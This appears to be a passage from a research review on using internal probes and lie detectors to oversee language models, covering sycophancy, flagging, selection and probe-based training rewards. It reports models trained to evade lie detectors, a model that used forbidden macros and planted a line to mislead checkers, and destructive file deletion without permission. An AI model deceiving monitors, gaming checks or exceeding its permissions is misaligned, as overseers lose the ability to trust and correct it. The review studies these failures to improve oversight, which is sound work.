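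Chen and colleagues examined only questions on which the model gave way, and got a different result for stated opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reaches the last token's vector around layer 12, but the model doesn't start to select an answer until layer 17. The heads that then retrieve the answer encode the correct option when the user has stated no opinion, and the user's option when there is one. The opinion seems to redirect the retrieval before the right answer appears, so the model may have no finished right answer to override. An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), also traced the change to late layers, but other researchers have often cited it as evidence that the model has the correct answer and suppresses it.

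When the user merely expressed doubt, Chen and colleagues found attention heads that strongly encode the correct answer while pushing the model away from it. But the experiment used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the correct answer was always the one it had already given. The heads may therefore encode the model's earlier answer rather than the correct one. Testing questions that the model first answered incorrectly would distinguish these two explanations.

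Some evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which the reasoning and the final answer disagree under sustained pressure. In 84% of these cases, the correct option was still the most probable at the point where the answer belongs. This result is about output probabilities and doesn't show what the activations represent. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activations at the ends of sentences predicted how strongly a reasoning model leaned towards the user's wrong answer, explaining up to 74% of the variation. A gradual lean like this fits an estimate that changes at least as well as it fits a fixed belief that the model hides.

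Two probe results described earlier also count against the idea that the correct answer survives unchanged inside the model. Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored near chance on sycophantic lies in chat models, and the correctness probe in *Not One Belief* followed whichever answer the model kept.

Researchers have shown many times that models that give in to pressure from users can answer correctly without it. They have also shown, in a dozen models, that user errors leave a trace in the model's internal activity on average. They have much less evidence that a model still represents the right answer at the moment it gives in. A direct test would use a probe that separates right from wrong answers when agreement with the user is held fixed, and count how often it still scores the right answer higher when the model gives in.

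The training data for such a probe matters a great deal. Suppose the vectors for agreement and correctness, $v_A$ and $v_C$, are perpendicular and equally long, and 90% of right answers in the training data agree with the user but only 10% of wrong ones do. A difference-of-means probe for right answers would then point along $v_C + 0.8\,v_A$. It would still score a correct disagreement above a sycophantic agreement, but by only a fifth of the gap between a right and a wrong answer that both agree with the user.

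## What such a direction could do for oversight

People who supervise AI systems could use an internal direction for good answers to score what a model writes. They could then use the scores to flag doubtful answers for review, to choose the best of several candidates, or as a reward in training. Flagging needs scores that are comparable across questions, since one cut-off has to work for all of them. Choosing only requires scores that correctly rank answers to the same question. Training is the most demanding use, because the score has to stay accurate while training changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

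### Flagging doubtful answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are wrong. A probe catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. The number of flags is

$$0.90 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 90 + 495 = 585$$

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, about 15%, are wrong. The flags would still help human reviewers, who could find 90 of the 100 errors by reading 6% of the answers. But automatically withholding every flagged answer would suppress more than five right answers for each wrong one.

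Few correctness probes can catch 90% of wrong answers while wrongly flagging only 5% of right ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 if scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. The truth probe that Bao and colleagues used to filter trivia answers is more typical. Their figures imply that it rejected about 36% of the wrong answers and 6–7% of the right ones. Most of its rejections were correct only because nearly half of the answers were wrong. If 1% of answers were wrong, the same probe would raise about 36 correct flags and 650 false ones per 10,000 answers.

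A direction for expected success could flag answers in which the model had low confidence. It would miss confident mistakes, and so would a truth direction if the model had learned false information. A reward direction might flag a correct answer for being blunt or badly formatted. A direction for agreement would do the most harm when the user is wrong, because it would flag answers that correct the user and pass answers that repeat the error.

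Lies are a more promising target than honest mistakes, because a lying model represents its own answer as false. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on strategic deception that was not in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 for these probes. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, about half of the flagged answers would be lies.

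Tests on a wider range of lies have gone much worse. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models produced. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

In the hardest dataset, models claim not to know the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they do. A standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of only 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A detector can therefore appear to find lies in this dataset when it only responds to the words "I do not know".

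To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest denials with the same wording. On this comparison, their three main directions, which came from contrasting deceptive and honest role-play, did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. They derived another direction by placing the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could, so the wording of the reply could not affect the direction. This one did better, separating lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third.

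A probe can transfer perfectly between subjects and still have this kind of problem. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to detect lies about geography, science or history in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A probe trained on any one of these subjects had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that began a "fiction game", while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

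Nyoma then trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 between families. This is better evidence of a shared signal than the perfect scores, but the probes could still be detecting the instruction to deceive, which both games include. Transfer between families was also fragile. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, perhaps because the padding itself disturbed Phi-3.

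Even a perfect lie detector would miss harmful answers that a model represents as right. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes detected a lying model 96–100% of the time but missed one that had come to treat its harmful behaviour as justified.

### Choosing among candidate answers

Detecting how hard a question is doesn't help a probe choose among answers to that question. Some probes are therefore much less useful for this than they appear, such as the one for Qwen3-Coder that mainly identified which programming problems the model tends to fail.

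Picking the right answer also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 within a question, with normally distributed scores. With one right answer and nine wrong ones, the probe ranks the right answer first only about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Expected success can help researchers choose between candidate answers only if they measure it after each one. A truth direction should work when the wrong candidates make false statements, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from an equally true statement that doesn't answer the question. A reward direction can, though it may also give higher scores for formatting or politeness.

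Selection can greatly amplify a preference for agreement. Suppose a model repeats a user's false claim in 5% of its answers. If it writes 32 independent candidates, the chance that at least one repeats the claim is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

A selector that always prefers agreement would therefore turn a 5% rate of sycophancy into 81%.

Probes can still choose well when researchers train them for the task, as in the SWIFT method for mathematics. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found the same for factual errors. They had Gemma-3-12B propose up to 256 ways to correct or retract each false claim in its own writing. Choosing among the proposals with their probes produced a successful repair nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about repair quality that its ratings did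 not reflect.

However, these probes are not evidence for a general direction. They are small attention-based networks that take many tokens as input, and Prasad and colleagues needed separate probes for corrections and retractions because a good retraction differs from a good correction.

### Using a probe as a training signal

The choice of feature matters even more when a probe is used to train a model than when it is used to select among answers the model has already written. If the probe gives high scores to some kinds of wrong answer, training can make those answers more common. Rewarding expected success could teach a model to sound certain, since pushing Qwen along the value axis made it backtrack less and explain less. Rewarding agreement would train sycophancy directly. A truth direction is a better candidate, but a model could score well on it by making only safe, trivial statements.

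Cundy and Gleave studied what happens when a model has a reason to deceive. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant has some information, a user asks about it, and one reply is truthful while the other contradicts the information. In one example, a chief financial officer asks about problems with an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. A linear lie detector, trained on 5% of the examples, then helped to label the rest:

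| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| A lie that the detector misses | +2 |
| A truthful reply | +1 |
| A lie that the detector catches | −1 |

These rewards represent reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector alerts them. If the detector caught a random share $q$ of lies, the average reward for lying would be $2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$. This exceeds the reward of 1 for truth only when $q$ is below one third, so a detector that catches 60% of lies should give honesty the higher average reward.

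It wasn't enough with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from their relative scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time. They could do this because the detector misses some kinds of lie more often than others, and a model that tries many replies can find those kinds.

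After GRPO training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the model's replies were lies, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. With DPO, fewer than 25% of replies were lies at realistic detection rates. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of replies, so the model has much less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point also helped, which GRPO normally does through KL regularisation. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every reply followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

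Prasad and colleagues had more success using probes to reduce false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or not. They trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false. Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each claim the second probe flagged. Further probes, trained on Gemini's judgments, scored the result, and the score was used as a reward to train Gemma.

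The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims after training. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while Gemma was writing, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The other 13 came from repairing individual claims. Most of the reduction therefore depended on using the probes while Gemma wrote, not just on training with them.

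Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by making fewer claims. Probe rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000. But the monitor caught only 56–61% of false claims, even though the probe that judged claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data.

Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could not raise its score by changing its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same precaution when training a model to write practice tasks. It also points out that an accurate probe can be a poor reward. If the probe gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, the model learns almost nothing.

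Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model doesn't prevent the model being trained from finding text that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model, and the trained models still evaded it by changing what they wrote. The different outcomes may be due more to the incentives than to the probes, because Cundy and Gleave rewarded undetected lies more than truth, whereas nothing in the training by Prasad and colleagues favoured false claims. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might still produce evasion.

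Gemini supplied the labels for these probes and also judged the final results. Although Prasad and colleagues audited its verdicts by hand, a claim that consistently fooled Gemini could have passed both checks.

### When nobody can check the answer

Human labels have the same weakness. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $a$ be 1 if a careful person would call it correct and 0 if not. On questions that people can check reliably, $c = a$ for every example, so training a probe to predict correctness produces exactly the same probe as training it to predict approval. No amount of such data can show which of the two the probe will track on questions that people can't check reliably. For example, a long proof with a gap that no reviewer would notice has $c = 0$ and $a = 1$. A probe that tracks correctness would give this proof a low score, while one that tracks approval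 would give it a high score, and the people using the probe can't tell which score is right.

Predictable mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 3% of the training answers in a consistent way, a probe for approval can fit every label. A perfect probe for correctness would appear to get 3% wrong, so training would favour the probe for approval.

Jayabahu demonstrated the ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

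Reinforcement learning had trained one Gemma model to deceive rivals every time. A truth probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, which is the same as an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. The information about the truth was still there, since a probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as much training data and may simply have detected a copy of the bit in the prompt.

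The labels alone do not determine which reading a probe learns. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes fitted only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing a probe on more ally data doesn't show which reading it learned either. With one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals. A laboratory that refits its probe each time it changes a model could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

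Jayabahu could resolve the ambiguity because the true bit was known in every rival conversation. Nobody has the corresponding labels for questions beyond human ability. Including questions that specialists have settled but most people get wrong would help rule out a probe that tracks popular opinion, but not one that tracks specialists' opinion.

### What easy-to-hard tests can show

One response is to train a probe on easy questions, where the labels are reliable, and hope that it works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, a model trained on addition learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if the first digit was one too high.

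They fitted probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the average AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's false labels, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder. Among the datasets where the gap was large enough to measure well, recovery on hard questions ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for sentiment.

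This is good evidence that a probe doesn't have to follow a model's false output, even on questions harder than those it was trained on. But the hard questions were only the hardest quarter of each dataset, such as sums with larger numbers, and people still know the answers, which Mallen and colleagues explain they need to score the probes. Their test can therefore distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what the model says, but not from one that tracks what a competent person would approve.

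They also taught the false answers by lightly fine-tuning models that had already learned the facts. A model that had always been rewarded for approved answers might represent truth differently. Easy-to-hard transfer can also fail without deception, as it did when Poulis and colleagues moved from simple facts to longer counts.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the tests more like real use. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on comparisons of numbers. They also tested methods that use no labels, such as CCS, on the harder material itself. Each mathematics problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and they added an irrelevant cue to one of the two at random.

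Agreement and politics interfered with the methods much more than superficial features did. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the cue was a character who agreed with the solution. They usually lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. Nearly all methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

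Probes trained on easy tasks sometimes transferred well to harder ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained only on number comparisons separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67. The methods also produced scores about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics, so a confident score doesn't show that the model can answer a question correctly.

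Methods that don't use human labels avoid the mistakes in those labels, but they can't identify the property people want unless it already stands out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is unrelated to how the model rates poems.

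If easy-to-hard transfer were predictable, nobody would need to check the hard answers. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that confirming an easy task is a good substitute for a hard one requires some way to evaluate the hard one. Mallen and colleagues describe a partial solution called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check the result. If a probe trained on the non-experts' labels matched the experts' labels where the two disagreed, that would be better evidence of transfer than a probe that merely worked on larger sums. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could still go unnoticed on tasks beyond the experts' own ability.

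### Evidence from the strongest models

Most of these results come from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Evidence about stronger models comes more from case studies than from transfer tests. In the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic describes monitoring reinforcement learning with sparse autoencoder features that represent concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The system card does not name the correctness of an answer as one of these concepts.

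Anthropic sampled training transcripts and flagged those on which a feature's activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based system then removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most concerning of the rest. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found through the features but never used the features directly as a training signal.

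One case shows that a strong model can distinguish doing a task from satisfying a grader. Anthropic told an early version of the model to complete a task without macros, a kind of automated script. The model used macros anyway and added an unused line to its program, "No_macro_used=True". A tool that translates activations into text described the line as a signal to "potential checkers" and a possible way to cheat detection, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced the model's behavior.

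The system card also contains evidence against treating positive internal states as a sign of good behaviour. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In other tests, a representation of desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task and fell when it cheated. Readings along a direction for how well things are going could therefore improve just when a supervisor should be most concerned.

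Strong models may also represent whether a situation is a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. If researchers train a lie detector on staged lies and ordinary honest conversations, it could learn to detect the staging rather than the lying. It would then pass tests built the same way but miss lies in real use. The honest examples therefore need to be staged as well.
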